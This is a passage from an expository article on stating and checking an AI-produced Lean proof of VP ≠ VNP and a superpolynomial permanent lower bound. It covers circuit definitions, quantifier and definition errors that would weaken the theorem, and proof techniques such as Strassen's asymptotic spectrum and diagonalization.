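The list for x⁸ has four entries, three of which are operations, so its size could be defined as four or three. Bürgisser counts only the operations, while *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) counts every node, including variables and constants. The choice hardly matters, because each operation has two inputs, so s operations use at most 2s variables and constants, and the two counts differ by a factor of at most 3. Making the constant c in Claude's bound slightly smaller is enough to account for that factor.

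Other conventions also change the size at most polynomially. *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* arranges the gates in layers that alternate between + and ×. If gates can only take inputs from the layer just before them, a value needed in a later layer has to be carried there by adding 0 or multiplying by 1 in each layer between. A circuit with s gates has at most s layers, so this adds at most about s² gates. Some authors let a gate add or multiply any number of inputs at once, and a gate with t inputs can be replaced by t − 1 gates with two inputs each.

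Wesonga's circuits have a separate output node, and the wire leading to it adds 1 to the depth, so the theorem about circuits of depth d has the condition `circuit.depth ≤ d + 1` in Lean. A reader who skips the definition of depth could mistake this for a theorem about circuits of depth d + 1.

Constants make a larger difference. *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (2020) uses the usual definition, in which a circuit can start from any element of the field. The constructor "const" above also accepts any element of K, and the usual measure of size does not count the operations that would be needed to produce that element. Over the real numbers, a circuit may contain π, although no finite sequence of additions and multiplications produces π from 1.

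*Circuit complexity, proof complexity, and polynomial identity testing* (2014) also describes a stricter model, the constant-free circuit. The only constants it starts with are 0, 1 and −1. It has to build all others, and the gates that build them count towards the size. For example, it can build 13 with five gates: 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 6 = 12 and 12 + 1 = 13. In general, an integer with b binary digits takes at most 2(b − 1) gates. But over the rational numbers no constant-free circuit can produce ½, because sums and products of integers are integers.

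Constant-free circuits can use only 0, 1 and −1 as constants, while general circuits can use any field element. Over a fixed finite field, both models define the same class VP because there are only finitely many constants to build. Over an infinite field, a lower bound for constant-free circuits does not rule out polynomial-size circuits for the permanent that use a few well-chosen constants. Lean code that allowed only 0, 1 and −1 would therefore prove less than Valiant's conjecture.

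### A polynomial, not a function

The list describes a computation, and what it computes is defined by assigning a value to each position, starting from the top. When the values are polynomials, an entry `var 3` gets the polynomial consisting of variable 3 alone, and an entry `const a` gets the constant polynomial `a`. An entry `add j k` gets the sum of the polynomials at positions `j` and `k`, and `mul j k` gets their product. Lean accepts a recursive definition like this only if it is guaranteed to end. This one ends because each recursive step goes to an earlier position.

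One could instead plug numbers in for the variables and let each gate compute a number. The circuit would then compute a function. In Lean, the difference is visible in the type of the result:

- MvPolynomial (Fin n) K is Mathlib's type of polynomials in n variables.
- (Fin n → K) → K is the type of functions that take n numbers from K and return one.

Over the field with two elements, x² and x are different polynomials but define the same function. There are only four functions from this field to itself, and each is defined by infinitely many polynomials in one variable.

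Over an infinite field, two polynomials that agree on every input are equal, so it makes no difference whether a circuit must compute the polynomial itself or only its values. It does matter over finite fields, which Claude's theorem also covers, because different polynomials can agree on every input there. Chatterjee and Tengse point out that computing a polynomial exactly is at least as hard as computing its function, since any circuit for the polynomial also gives the right values. A lower bound for functions would therefore be the stronger theorem.

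A proof that the permanent's function over the field with three elements has no small algebraic circuits would also rule out small logic circuits for it, the kind ordinary computers use. When x and y are 0 or 1, x·y is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1, so an algebraic circuit can imitate AND and NOT gates. Small logic circuits for the function would therefore give small algebraic circuits. Fortnow stresses on the blog Computational Complexity that VP ≠ VNP does not imply a separation for logic circuits.

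### Circuits and Turing machines

Complexity theorists define P and NP with Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape one step at a time. In June 2026, Fortnow reported on his blog (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no AI would produce a full Lean proof that P is closed under complement. The proof is trivial on paper, since it only swaps the answers "yes" and "no".

Fortnow explained the difficulty that October in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), using a theorem of Clemens Lautemann about problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve. Let A(x, r) be the algorithm's answer on input x with random bits r. Lautemann showed that the correct answer is "yes" exactly when there are strings z₁, …, zₘ such that, for every string y, at least one of A(x, z₁ ⊕ y), …, A(x, zₘ ⊕ y) is "yes", where ⊕ is bitwise XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings differ.

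The clever part of the proof is a probability argument, which Claude could formalize in Lean without too much trouble. The argument needs nᵏ · 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, which fails for some short inputs (for k = 2, at n = 2, 3 and 4). The Lean proof has to treat these inputs separately, a step people skip on paper.

The laborious part is a step so obvious that Fortnow left it out of an earlier written proof. If A runs in polynomial time, then so does the test that computes each zᵢ ⊕ y, runs A on each result, and combines the answers with OR. Proving this from the definition requires constructing a Turing machine that performs the test, proving it correct, and bounding its number of steps.

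Alan Cobham described polynomial time without machines, using a few basic functions and rules for building new ones. But Fortnow shows that even XOR is awkward to define this way, because Cobham's recursion removes bits from one number at a time and computing XOR means going through two numbers together. Fortnow gets around this with four helper functions and an extra number as a counter.

These obstacles make proofs long but not impossible. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof that L = RL = BPL, a theorem about machines with very little memory, and Fortnow added a note that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post. Before AI did this work, researchers did it themselves. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) recounts that Forster and colleagues wrote some 19,000 lines about Turing machines in the proof assistant Rocq and then judged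 such machines "inherently infeasible" for formalizing complexity theory. The paper instead defines complexity classes by logical formulas and proves 73 completeness results that way.

Algebraic circuits avoid most of this work. Over the field with two elements, the XOR of two bits is their sum, so a circuit for the XOR of two n-bit strings consists of n addition gates. Counting these gates replaces bounding a running time. Because VP allows an unrelated circuit for each n, nobody has to prove that a program can produce the circuits quickly.

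Combining circuits is also simple. If a list of s entries computes f and a list of t entries computes g, then a list for f·g consists of the first list, the second list with s added to every position it refers to, and a final multiplication, for a total of s + t + 1 entries. Lean still requires a proof that the renumbering leaves the second circuit's polynomial unchanged, but one proof covers all circuits. Meiburg expected more trouble when the two circuits share a part that should not be duplicated. A graph whose nodes have meaningful labels handles that case better, so Meiburg suggested keeping several definitions, with functions that convert one into another and proofs of how each conversion changes the size.

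Lower-bound proofs can also use the list, by tracking some quantity from one entry to the next. The simplest such quantity is the degree. Variables have degree 1 and constants degree 0. An addition cannot raise the largest degree so far, and a multiplication can at most double it. After k multiplications, the degree is at most 2ᵏ, so no circuit can compute x¹⁰²⁴ with fewer than ten multiplications.

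## How VP, VNP and the theorem are stated in Lean

A circuit computes a single polynomial, but VP and VNP are classes of families of polynomials, so their definitions must cover infinitely many circuits. Press accounts of the release give Claude's theorems only in words, so the code below is a reconstruction from those accounts and the textbook definitions. It uses the list of gates from the previous section. Anthropic's Statement.lean may use different names and layout.

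### Families and polynomial bounds

In written mathematics, a family is a sequence of polynomials f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. In Lean, a polynomial in four variables and one in nine have different types, and all the terms of an ordinary sequence must have the same type. A family can instead be represented as a dependent function, whose output type can vary with the input.

```lean
structure PolyFamily (K : Type) [Field K] where
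  vars : ℕ → ℕ
  poly : (n : ℕ) → MvPolynomial (Fin (vars n)) K

def PolyBounded (s : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, s n ≤ n ^ c + c
```

A family consists of a function vars, which gives the number of variables of the n-th polynomial, and a second function, which gives the polynomial itself. For the permanent, vars n is n², so the matrix entries must be numbered from 0 to n² − 1 instead of indexed by (row, column) pairs. Mathlib has a function for this renumbering.

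PolyBounded requires a single exponent c to work for every n. The "+ c" at the end only matters for small n. Without it, the polynomial (n + 1)² would fail the condition at n = 1, where its value is 4 but 1ᶜ is 1 for every c.

VP then takes three conditions, on the number of variables, the degree and the circuit size:

```lean
def InVP {K : Type} [Field K] (f : PolyFamily K) : Prop :=
  PolyBounded f.vars ∧
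  PolyBounded (fun n => (f.poly n).totalDegree) ∧
  ∃ s : ℕ → ℕ, PolyBounded s ∧
    ∀ n, ∃ C : Circuit K (f.vars n),
      C.length ≤ s n ∧ C.eval = f.poly n
```

C.eval is the polynomial at the circuit's output position. The last condition requires a polynomially bounded function s and, for each n, some circuit with at most s n entries that computes the n-th polynomial. Because "∃ C" comes after "∀ n", the circuits for different n can be unrelated.

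The definition requires an actual circuit C instead of a polynomial bound on the minimal circuit size, because Mathlib sets the minimum of an empty set of natural numbers to 0. With a bound on minimal size, if circuits were defined so narrowly that some polynomial had none, that polynomial would have size 0 and count as the easiest to compute.

### The sum that defines VNP

A family f is in VNP if each fₙ is the sum of gₙ(x, e) over all 0-1 values of the extra variables e, for some g in VP. In Lean, this becomes:

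```lean
def InVNP {K : Type} [Field K] (f : PolyFamily K) : Prop :=
  ∃ (m : ℕ → ℕ)
    (g : (n : ℕ) → MvPolynomial (Fin (f.vars n + m n)) K),
    InVP ⟨fun n => f.vars n + m n, g⟩ ∧
    ∀ n, f.poly n = ∑ e : Fin (m n) → Bool,
      MvPolynomial.aeval
        (Fin.append MvPolynomial.X (fun j => if e j then 1 else 0))
        (g n)
```

The number of extra variables is m n. An element e of the type Fin (m n) → Bool assigns "true" or "false" to each of them, so the sum has 2^(m n) terms. Mathlib's aeval replaces the variables of a polynomial. Here it leaves the first f.vars n variables unchanged and replaces the rest with 1 or 0. If m n is 0, the only assignment is the empty one, and the sum is gₙ.

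The definition has no separate bounds on m or on the degree of f, because both follow from g being in VP. The m extra variables are among the variables of g, so there can be only polynomially many of them, and substituting numbers for variables never raises the degree.

### The 2 × 2 permanent as a sum

To prove in Lean that the permanent is in VNP, one has to supply m and g and show that the sum comes out right. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), there are four extra variables, y₁₁, y₁₂, y₂₁ and y₂₂, one for each entry. A value of 1 means that the entry is chosen. The summand is

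g = (a·y₁₁ + b·y₁₂)(c·y₂₁ + d·y₂₂) · (1 − y₁₁y₁₂)(1 − y₂₁y₂₂)(1 − y₁₁y₂₁)(1 − y₁₂y₂₂).

The first two factors add up the chosen entries in each row and multiply the results. Each of the other four becomes 0 if both of its entries are chosen, and the four pairs are exactly those that share a row or a column. (The version in the background section also multiplied by the row sums of y. They are unnecessary here, because a row with nothing chosen already makes one of the first two factors 0.)

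The sixteen settings of the four variables contribute as follows.

| Chosen entries | Settings | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None in at least one row | 7 | 0, because that row's sum is 0 |
| At least one in each row, and both in some row | 5 | 0, because of 1 − y₁₁y₁₂ or 1 − y₂₁y₂₂ |
| One in each row, in the same column | 2 | 0, because of 1 − y₁₁y₂₁ or 1 − y₁₂y₂₂ |
| One in each row, in different columns | 2 | ad and bc |

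The total is ad + bc, the permanent. Without the last two factors, which enforce the column conditions, the settings in the third row of the table would also contribute ac and bd. The total would then be ac + ad + bc + bd. This equals (a + b)(c + d), the product of the row sums, which takes only three operations to compute.

The same formula works for every n. It has n² extra variables, and a circuit can compute the summand with 4n³ − 2n² − 1 operations. That is 23 operations for n = 2 and 106,199 for n = 30, even though the sum for n = 30 has 2⁹⁰⁰ terms. The degree is 2n³ − 2n² + 2n, which is also polynomially bounded.

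For general n, a Lean proof can't go through the settings one by one, but it can match the surviving settings with permutations. If every row has exactly one chosen entry, the setting defines a function from rows to columns. The column factors remove every setting in which two rows go to the same column, and a function from n rows to n columns that never repeats a column is a permutation. The surviving terms are therefore exactly the terms of the permanent. Nothing in this argument divides by 2, so the permanent is in VNP over every field, including those of characteristic 2.

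### The bound for the permanent

Claude's main theorem, the lower bound on circuits for the permanent, is stated without VP or VNP. Below, `perm K m` is the m × m permanent with numbered variables, and `sorry` again replaces the proof.

```lean
theorem permanent_bound (K : Type) [Field K] (h : (2 : K) ≠ 0) :
    ∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧ ∃ m₀ : ℕ, ∀ m ≥ m₀,
      ∀ C : Circuit K (m * m), C.eval = perm K m →
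        (m : ℝ) ^ (c * Real.log m ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ)) < C.length := sorry
```

For any field in which 2 ≠ 0, there are a positive constant c and an m₀ such that, for every m ≥ m₀, every circuit for the m × m permanent has more gates than the bound.

Sources write the bound in different but equivalent forms. Aaronson writes it as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity uses base 2 instead of e. Since m^x = exp(x · log m), the bound above equals exp(c · (log m)^(4/3)), and changing the base of the exponential only changes c.

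Leaving out the ": ℝ" in the exponent would make the theorem trivial. If the cube root is written as ^ (1 / 3), Lean by default treats 1 and 3 as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1 / 3 is 0. Anything to the power 0 is 1, so the bound shrinks to mᶜ for some positive c. That bound is easy to prove, because a circuit for the permanent needs an entry for each of the m² variables. The kernel would accept the proof, and the statement would look almost the same.

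Even the correct statement gives no information about any particular matrix size. If c were 1, the exponent would exceed 4 only when the natural logarithm of m exceeds 64, at about m = 6 × 10²⁷. Below that, the bound would be smaller than m⁴, which is roughly the size of Berkowitz's circuits for the determinant. The theorem is about growth, so it does not rule out a fairly small circuit for the 30 × 30 permanent.

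Faisal states the bound "for some constant c and all large m", which leaves open whether the same c works for all fields. In the code above, the field K comes before c, so c can depend on K. A single c for all fields would give a stronger theorem, but this isn't necessary for Valiant's conjecture, which is stated for each field separately.

### Why the theorem needs the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial

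The hypothesis h in the code excludes characteristic 2, where the permanent equals the determinant and the statement would be false. 新智元 explains that separating the classes in characteristic 2 takes a different polynomial. The theorem for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial covers this case. It has the same form as permanent_bound, but with that polynomial in place of the permanent and without h.

This polynomial also has to be defined carefully. Its sum should run only over single cycles through all n vertices, but Mathlib's property IsCycle also holds for a permutation that moves some elements in one cycle and fixes the rest. On three vertices, IsCycle holds for the three permutations that swap two vertices and fix the third, so a definition that used it alone would give a polynomial with five terms instead of two. The definition therefore has to add the condition that no vertex is fixed.

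With IsCycle alone, the lower bound would still be true but weaker. Every unwanted term contains a variable for an edge from a vertex to itself. Setting those variables to 0 turns the five-term polynomial into the correct one without adding any operations, so the incorrect polynomial is at least as hard to compute. A lower bound for the incorrect polynomial would not automatically apply to the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial.

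To separate VP from VNP, one also needs to show that the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is in VNP. One way is to let the extra variables describe a tour, with z(i,t) = 1 if the tour is at vertex i at time t. The summand is a product of three parts:

- the variable z(1,1), which makes the tour start at vertex 1
- a factor 1 − zz′ for every two positions that share a vertex or a time
- for each time t, the sum over all i and j of z(i,t)·z(j,t+1)·x(i,j), where the time after n is 1 again.

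For n = 3, only two of the 512 settings of the nine variables give nonzero terms. The tour 1, 2, 3 gives x₁₂x₂₃x₃₁, and the tour 1, 3, 2 gives x₁₃x₃₂x₂₁.

Without the factor z(1,1), the sum would count every cycle n times, once for each possible starting vertex. Over the rational numbers, dividing by n would correct this. But in characteristic 2, every even n equals 0, so the sum would vanish whenever n is even.

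### The separation of the classes

VP ≠ VNP over every field now takes two lines:

```lean
theorem vp_ne_vnp (K : Type) [Field K] :
    ∃ f : PolyFamily K, InVNP f ∧ ¬ InVP f := sorry
```

This follows from the bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. If the family were in VP, then for some k the n-th polynomial would have a circuit with at most nᵏ + k entries. But the exponent in Claude's bound grows without limit, and once it exceeds k + 1, the bound is larger than nᵏ + k, which is a contradiction.

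The argument works in every characteristic, so the separation doesn't depend on the permanent bound. It also doesn't use Valiant's completeness theorems, since one family in VNP but not in VP is enough. The permanent bound matters separately because Valiant's conjecture has usually been about the permanent.

The bounds are also stronger than the separation requires. A family is outside VP if its circuits are too large for infinitely many n. Claude's bounds hold for every sufficiently large n, so they rule out, for example, small circuits that exist only when n is a power of 2.

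Lean sorts types into levels to avoid paradoxes, and the declaration `K : Type` limits "every field" to fields on the lowest level. These include the rational, real and complex numbers and all finite fields. The result still extends to fields on higher levels. A family of circuits, one for each n, uses only countably many constants, and these generate a countable field, which has a copy on the lowest level. Small circuits over a field on a higher level would therefore give small circuits over a field that the theorem covers, contradicting the theorem.

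According to Faisal, the paper proves the same bound for approximating circuits. The usual definition lets a circuit use an extra symbol ε, including in denominators. The circuit approximates f if its output is f plus terms with positive powers of ε, which disappear as ε goes to 0. For example, ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) equals x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3, which approximates x²y. An ordinary circuit is an approximating circuit that doesn't use ε, so a lower bound for approximating circuits is stronger. Stating it in Lean requires an additional definition for circuits whose constants are rational functions of ε.

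### Errors that would weaken the theorem

The kernel doesn't check whether InVP defines VP. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the general problem with seven tiny Lean files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another treats 1 as prime. Three of the seven rely on misleading definitions or types. These three pass every automated kernel check, including one by a second kernel, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the problem.

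The theorem is that some family is in VNP but not in VP. An error in the Lean definitions is dangerous if it makes VP too small or VNP too large, because the theorem then becomes easier to prove. If the error instead makes VP too large or VNP too small, the theorem becomes harder to prove, and a proof that passes the kernel still implies the real theorem.

This test depends on the exact form of the statement. The form with "∃ f" requires an f that is in VNP and outside VP. One could instead define VP and VNP as sets and write VP K ≠ VNP K, which looks more like the theorem's name, but this would also hold if VP contained something that VNP lacked. Suppose VP allowed all constants but VNP was built from circuits with only 0, 1 and −1. Over the rational numbers, the family whose members are all ½x would then be in VP and not in VNP, which would make VP K ≠ VNP K trivially true but would not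 prove the "∃ f" form.

VNP is defined through VP, so an error in InVP changes both classes, usually enlarging both or shrinking both. The effect on the theorem therefore depends on the specific error.

Allowing only the constants 0, 1 and −1 shrinks both classes over the rational numbers. The permanent stays in VNP, because the summand worked out above uses no other constants, so the result is the weaker theorem described in the previous section. Leaving out constants altogether would be a much worse mistake, because circuits over the rational numbers could then only add and multiply variables. No negative coefficients could appear, so no terms could cancel. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that such circuits for the permanent have exponential size. Anyone who made this mistake in Lean would be presenting their result as a proof of Valiant's conjecture, at least in characteristic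 0.

The effect of leaving out the degree bound depends on which definition lacks it. If only VP lacks the bound, the theorem's meaning doesn't change, because every family in VNP has polynomially bounded degree. If only VNP lacks it, the theorem becomes trivial, because repeated squaring would put the family x^(2ⁿ) in VNP with no extra variables, but its degree is too high for VP. If InVP lacks the bound and InVNP is built on it, both classes grow. The permanent would still separate them, but the statement alone would no longer guarantee that the separating family has low degree.

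**The order of quantifiers.** `PolyBounded` begins with `∃ c, ∀ n`. If it began with `∀ n, ∃ c`, c could change with n, and every function would be polynomially bounded, since c could be `s n`. If both classes used this version, VP would contain every family and the theorem would be false, so the kernel would reject any proof of it. The danger is an error in VNP alone, because the kernel could then accept a proof of a theorem about the wrong class.

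If the definition of VNP bounded variables and degree correctly but had the quantifiers in its circuit-size bound in the wrong order, VNP would contain every family with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree. A counting argument would then be enough to separate it from VP. For example, with 20 variables over the field with two elements, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 products of distinct variables. Each can have the coefficient 0 or 1, which gives 2 to the power 1,048,576 polynomials of degree at most 20. In a circuit with 10,000 entries, each entry has fewer than 2²⁸ possible forms, so there are fewer than 2 to the power 280,000 such lists of entries. Even allowing for the choice of output, almost all of the polynomials have no circuit of this size. The hard part of Valiant's conjecture is to prove that a specific family in the correctly defined VNP has no small circuits, and the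 incorrect definition would make that step unnecessary.

The same mistake would make the permanent bound trivial. If c could depend on m, one could choose c small enough that the bound is less than 2 for each m, and every circuit for a permanent with m at least 2 has more entries than that.

One can also test a definition by proving a positive result about it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) did this for another lower bound in Lean, which OpenAI posted on 24 November 2026. That bound concerns testing whether the items in a list are all different using tensor networks, an unusual model of computation. If the model could not solve the problem at all, any lower bound would hold vacuously, so the audit proved in Lean that a solution of polynomial size exists. It also proved a connection to ordinary logic circuits that carries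 the lower bound over to them.

For VP, a good test of this kind would be to prove in Lean that the determinant is in the class. Over the rational numbers, the proof would fail if the definition left out constants, because the determinant has negative coefficients. This test would not catch a definition that allows only the constants 0, 1 and −1, since Berkowitz's algorithm needs no others. Trying to prove that every polynomial has a circuit would catch it, because ½x has no circuit that uses only those constants.

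### Which theorem is easiest to read

A reader checking what Claude proved has less to read for the permanent bound than for the separation of VP and VNP. For the permanent bound, the reader has to check four definitions: a circuit, its length, the polynomial it computes, and the permanent. The permanent comes from Mathlib, as do fields, logarithms and real powers. The separation uses the same definition of a circuit and adds families, polynomial bounds, VP, the sum over 0-1 values and the substitution inside that sum.

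Most of the errors described above can't occur in the statement of the permanent bound. It needs no degree condition, because the permanent's degree is fixed, and it involves no second class that could be too large. Errors are still possible in the definition of a circuit, including its rules for constants and for counting gates, and in the bound itself, including its quantifiers and cube root.

The reader can then derive VP ≠ VNP from the permanent bound on paper, at least for characteristics other than 2. The bound exceeds every polynomial, so the permanent is not in VP, and the sum over 0-1 tables shows that it is in VNP. The same argument works for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, with the sum over tours, and also covers characteristic 2. People have checked these standard steps many times, so a reader may prefer them to a longer Lean statement.

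A consequence that Aaronson mentions would be even easier to read in Lean. If the n × n permanent is written as the determinant of an m × m matrix whose entries are polynomials of degree at most 1 in the permanent's variables, then m must be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). Mathlib has all the definitions this statement needs, so a reader would not have to check a definition of circuits. But the statement is weaker than VP ≠ VNP, because a polynomial with small circuits may need a determinant with as many as n^(C·log n) rows, for some constant C, and the bound does not rule out a determinant of that size for the permanent.

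## The argument the code has to carry

VP ≠ VNP follows in a few lines from a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial, so nearly all of the 73,000 lines of Lean presumably go into proving such a bound.

### How fast the bound grows

Claude's lower bound for the m × m permanent is m^(c·(log m)^(1/3)), or equivalently exp(c·(log m)^(4/3)). It exceeds a fixed power m^k once c·(log m)^(1/3) > k, that is, once log m > (k/c)³.

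If c = 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the bound passes m³ when log m exceeds 27, that is, when m exceeds 2²⁷, or about 134 million. The value c = 1 is only for illustration, and the true constant could be much smaller. If c = 0.1, log m would have to exceed 27,000, and m would have more than 8,000 digits.

| m | Bound for c = 1 | As a power of m | 2ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | 2¹⁶ | m² | 2²⁵⁶ |
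| 2²⁷ ≈ 134 million | 2⁸¹ | m³ | 2 to the power 134 million |
| 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2²⁵⁶ | m⁴ | 2 to the power 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The last column is there because Aaronson puts the best known upper bound at about 2ᵐ. The true circuit size lies between that and the theorem's lower bound, and the gap is enormous. Still, the theorem's bound is much higher than the old one of m² log m. 新智元 traces the previous best lower bounds for general circuits to work by Strassen in 1973 and by Walter Baur and Strassen in 1983.

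Small matrices are a poor guide to growth of this kind. A general construction by Bruno Grenet writes the n × n permanent as a determinant with 2ⁿ − 1 rows. This is the smallest possible size for n = 3, which needs 7 rows, and for n = 4, where *The determinantal complexity of the 4*4 permanent is 15* (2026) gives 15 as the minimum. But *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (2026) constructs determinants with about (2 − ε)ⁿ rows for some fixed ε > 0, which is fewer once n is large.

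### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

Fortnow outlines on the blog Computational Complexity how Claude's proof works. A variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum splits the problem into two cases. A rank argument settles one, and diagonalization settles the other.

Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum between 1986 and 1991 to study matrix multiplication. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (Vrana and Zuiddam, 2026) describes the theory in terms of tensors, which can be pictured as tables of numbers with three or more dimensions. A tensor can encode a task such as multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices. The notation s ≤ t means that linear changes of the inputs and outputs turn t into s, so any method for t also gives a method for s. The unit tensor ⟨r⟩ encodes r separate multiplications, so t ≤ ⟨r⟩ means r multiplications are enough for t. The smallest such r is the rank of t. For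 2 × 2 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 8 multiplications, and Strassen found a method with 7 in 1969.

The word "asymptotic" refers to combining many copies of a task. Combining n copies of 2 × 2 matrix multiplication gives the multiplication of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrices, which Strassen's method, applied at every level, does in 7ⁿ multiplications. The asymptotic rank is the limit, as n grows, of the n-th root of the number of multiplications needed. It is the average factor that each copy contributes to that number when n is large. Its value for 2 × 2 matrix multiplication is unknown, but it is at least 4 and, by a 2026 result, at most 2^(9/4), or about 4.76.

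A spectral point is a function f that assigns a non-negative number to every tensor. It has to satisfy four rules:

- f(⟨1⟩) = 1
- f adds when two tensors are placed side by side as separate tasks
- f multiplies when two tensors are combined by the product used above
- if s ≤ t, then f(s) ≤ f(t).

The first two rules imply f(⟨r⟩) = r. If r multiplications are enough for t, then t ≤ ⟨r⟩, and the last rule gives f(t) ≤ r. Every spectral point therefore gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications. The simplest spectral points are the flattening ranks. A flattening rank is the number of linearly independent slices when the table is cut into parallel slices. For 2 × 2 matrix multiplication this number is 4, which gives the lower bound of 4.

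Strassen's duality theorem states that these functions are the only obstacles. A tensor s reduces to t asymptotically, up to a vanishing overhead per copy, exactly when f(s) ≤ f(t) for every spectral point f. So if no such reduction exists, some spectral point f has f(s) > f(t).

A proof can use either outcome, taking the reduction as a construction or the spectral point as a measure of difficulty. It would be natural for Claude's proof to split into these two cases, but Fortnow doesn't describe them or explain what the variant changes. The theory doesn't depend on tensors. Vrana and Zuiddam prove their main results for abstract systems of objects that can be added, multiplied and compared, and they also apply them to graphs.

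Duality proves that a spectral point exists but gives no formula for it. Mathematicians have constructed several families of spectral points, but they don't know how to construct all of them. Vrana and Zuiddam note that if the known spectral points for three-dimensional tensors were the only ones, that would settle the long-standing question of how fast matrices can be multiplied. A proof by duality therefore has to use a function known only to satisfy the four rules. Such a proof can be written in Lean because Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use to prove that such functions exist.

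### What a rank argument can and cannot do

Rank arguments are much older than Claude's proof, and a computation that reads a matrix one row at a time shows how they work. After k rows, the computation holds w intermediate polynomials in the variables it has read. The final result is a sum of w products, each an intermediate polynomial times a polynomial in the unread variables.

We can write the coefficients of the permanent in a table, with a row for each monomial in the variables already read and a column for each monomial in the others. One product of the kind just described gives a table of rank at most 1, so a sum of w products gives rank at most w. After the first k rows of the n × n matrix have been read, the permanent's table has rank equal to the number of ways to choose k columns out of n, because those k rows can use any k columns of the matrix and the remaining rows must use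 the others. The computation therefore needs at least that many intermediate polynomials after row k.

For n = 4, the numbers for k = 0 to 4 are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 16, or 2⁴. In general they add up to 2ⁿ. *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* cites a lower bound of roughly this size for branching programs (a layered kind of computation) that use the rows in one fixed order.

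Keeping one intermediate polynomial for each set of columns is enough to attain this bound. Each polynomial is the permanent of the part of the matrix read so far in those columns. For a 13 × 13 matrix, that makes 8,192 polynomials. Antipov points out that the written-out formula has 6,227,020,800 terms.

The same argument applies to the determinant, because its signs don't change the rank of the table. So reading the determinant row by row also takes about 2ⁿ intermediate polynomials, but Berkowitz's circuits, which don't go row by row, compute it with about n⁴ gates. A simpler example is the product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)⋯(x₁₀ + y₁₀). It takes 19 operations, but its table, with the x variables on one side and the y variables on the other, has rank 1,024.

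High rank alone doesn't make a polynomial hard for general circuits. A rank argument also needs a restriction on the circuit, such as a fixed reading order. In Claude's proof, the split into cases presumably provides that restriction in one case and leaves the other to a different method.

### Diagonalization

Georg Cantor introduced diagonalization in 1891. Given a list of infinite sequences of zeros and ones, he built a new sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on. The new sequence therefore can't be on the list. Complexity theorists later used the same idea to prove that computers can solve more problems if they have more time.

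The previous section showed by counting that almost no polynomial in 20 variables over the field with two elements has a circuit with 10,000 entries. If we list these polynomials in a fixed order, the first one without such a circuit is a specific polynomial that is hard by construction. But its definition involves a search through all small circuits, so we have no reason to expect it to be in VNP.

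Over an infinite field such as the rational numbers, there are infinitely many circuits of any given size, because a circuit can contain any constant, so a proof can't go through them one at a time. But the circuits have only finitely many shapes, and a proof can treat the constants as unknowns. Claude's theorem covers every field, so its diagonalization has to handle infinite ones somehow.

A 1982 theorem by Ravi Kannan shows how diagonalization can be combined with a split into cases. It says that for every fixed k, some problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy has no logic circuits of size nᵏ. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes that starts with P and NP, and its second level is slightly above NP. If some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, that problem is already an example. If every problem in NP has such circuits, then the whole hierarchy collapses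 to its second level, by a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton. Diagonalization produces a problem higher up that has no circuits of size nᵏ, and the collapse places that problem in the second level. Kannan didn't have to know which case is true.

Claude's proof may follow this pattern. Aaronson described both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments as a difficult "compression" or "shortening" step followed by a diagonalization, though he stressed that this was an early impression. That would fit a proof by contradiction in which small circuits for the permanent make many other computations shorter too, and the diagonalization then produces a polynomial whose computation can't be that short. Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow describes the compression step in enough detail to confirm this.

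Diagonalization also helps explain how the proof could succeed where others failed. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified an obstacle they called natural proofs. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that is easy to test, that most functions have, and that no function with small circuits has. High rank is a typical example. Razborov and Rudich showed that if secure pseudorandom functions exist, no such property can separate easy functions from hard ones for ordinary logic circuits, because small circuits can then compute functions that look random. Diagonalization doesn't need a property that most functions have, because it builds one hard example. Aaronson expects this is how the two new proofs get around the obstacle.

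In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that the usual diagonalization arguments can't settle P versus NP. Those arguments would work equally well if all computers could consult the same outside source of answers, and with some sources P equals NP. Aaronson suspects that the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of this problem but can't yet explain how.

Researchers had put more hope in geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed in 2001. It aims to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and representation theory. According to 新智元, later work ruled out the tool they had originally relied on for a superpolynomial bound. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity says Claude's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, so the Lean project avoided the considerable work of formalizing that theory first.

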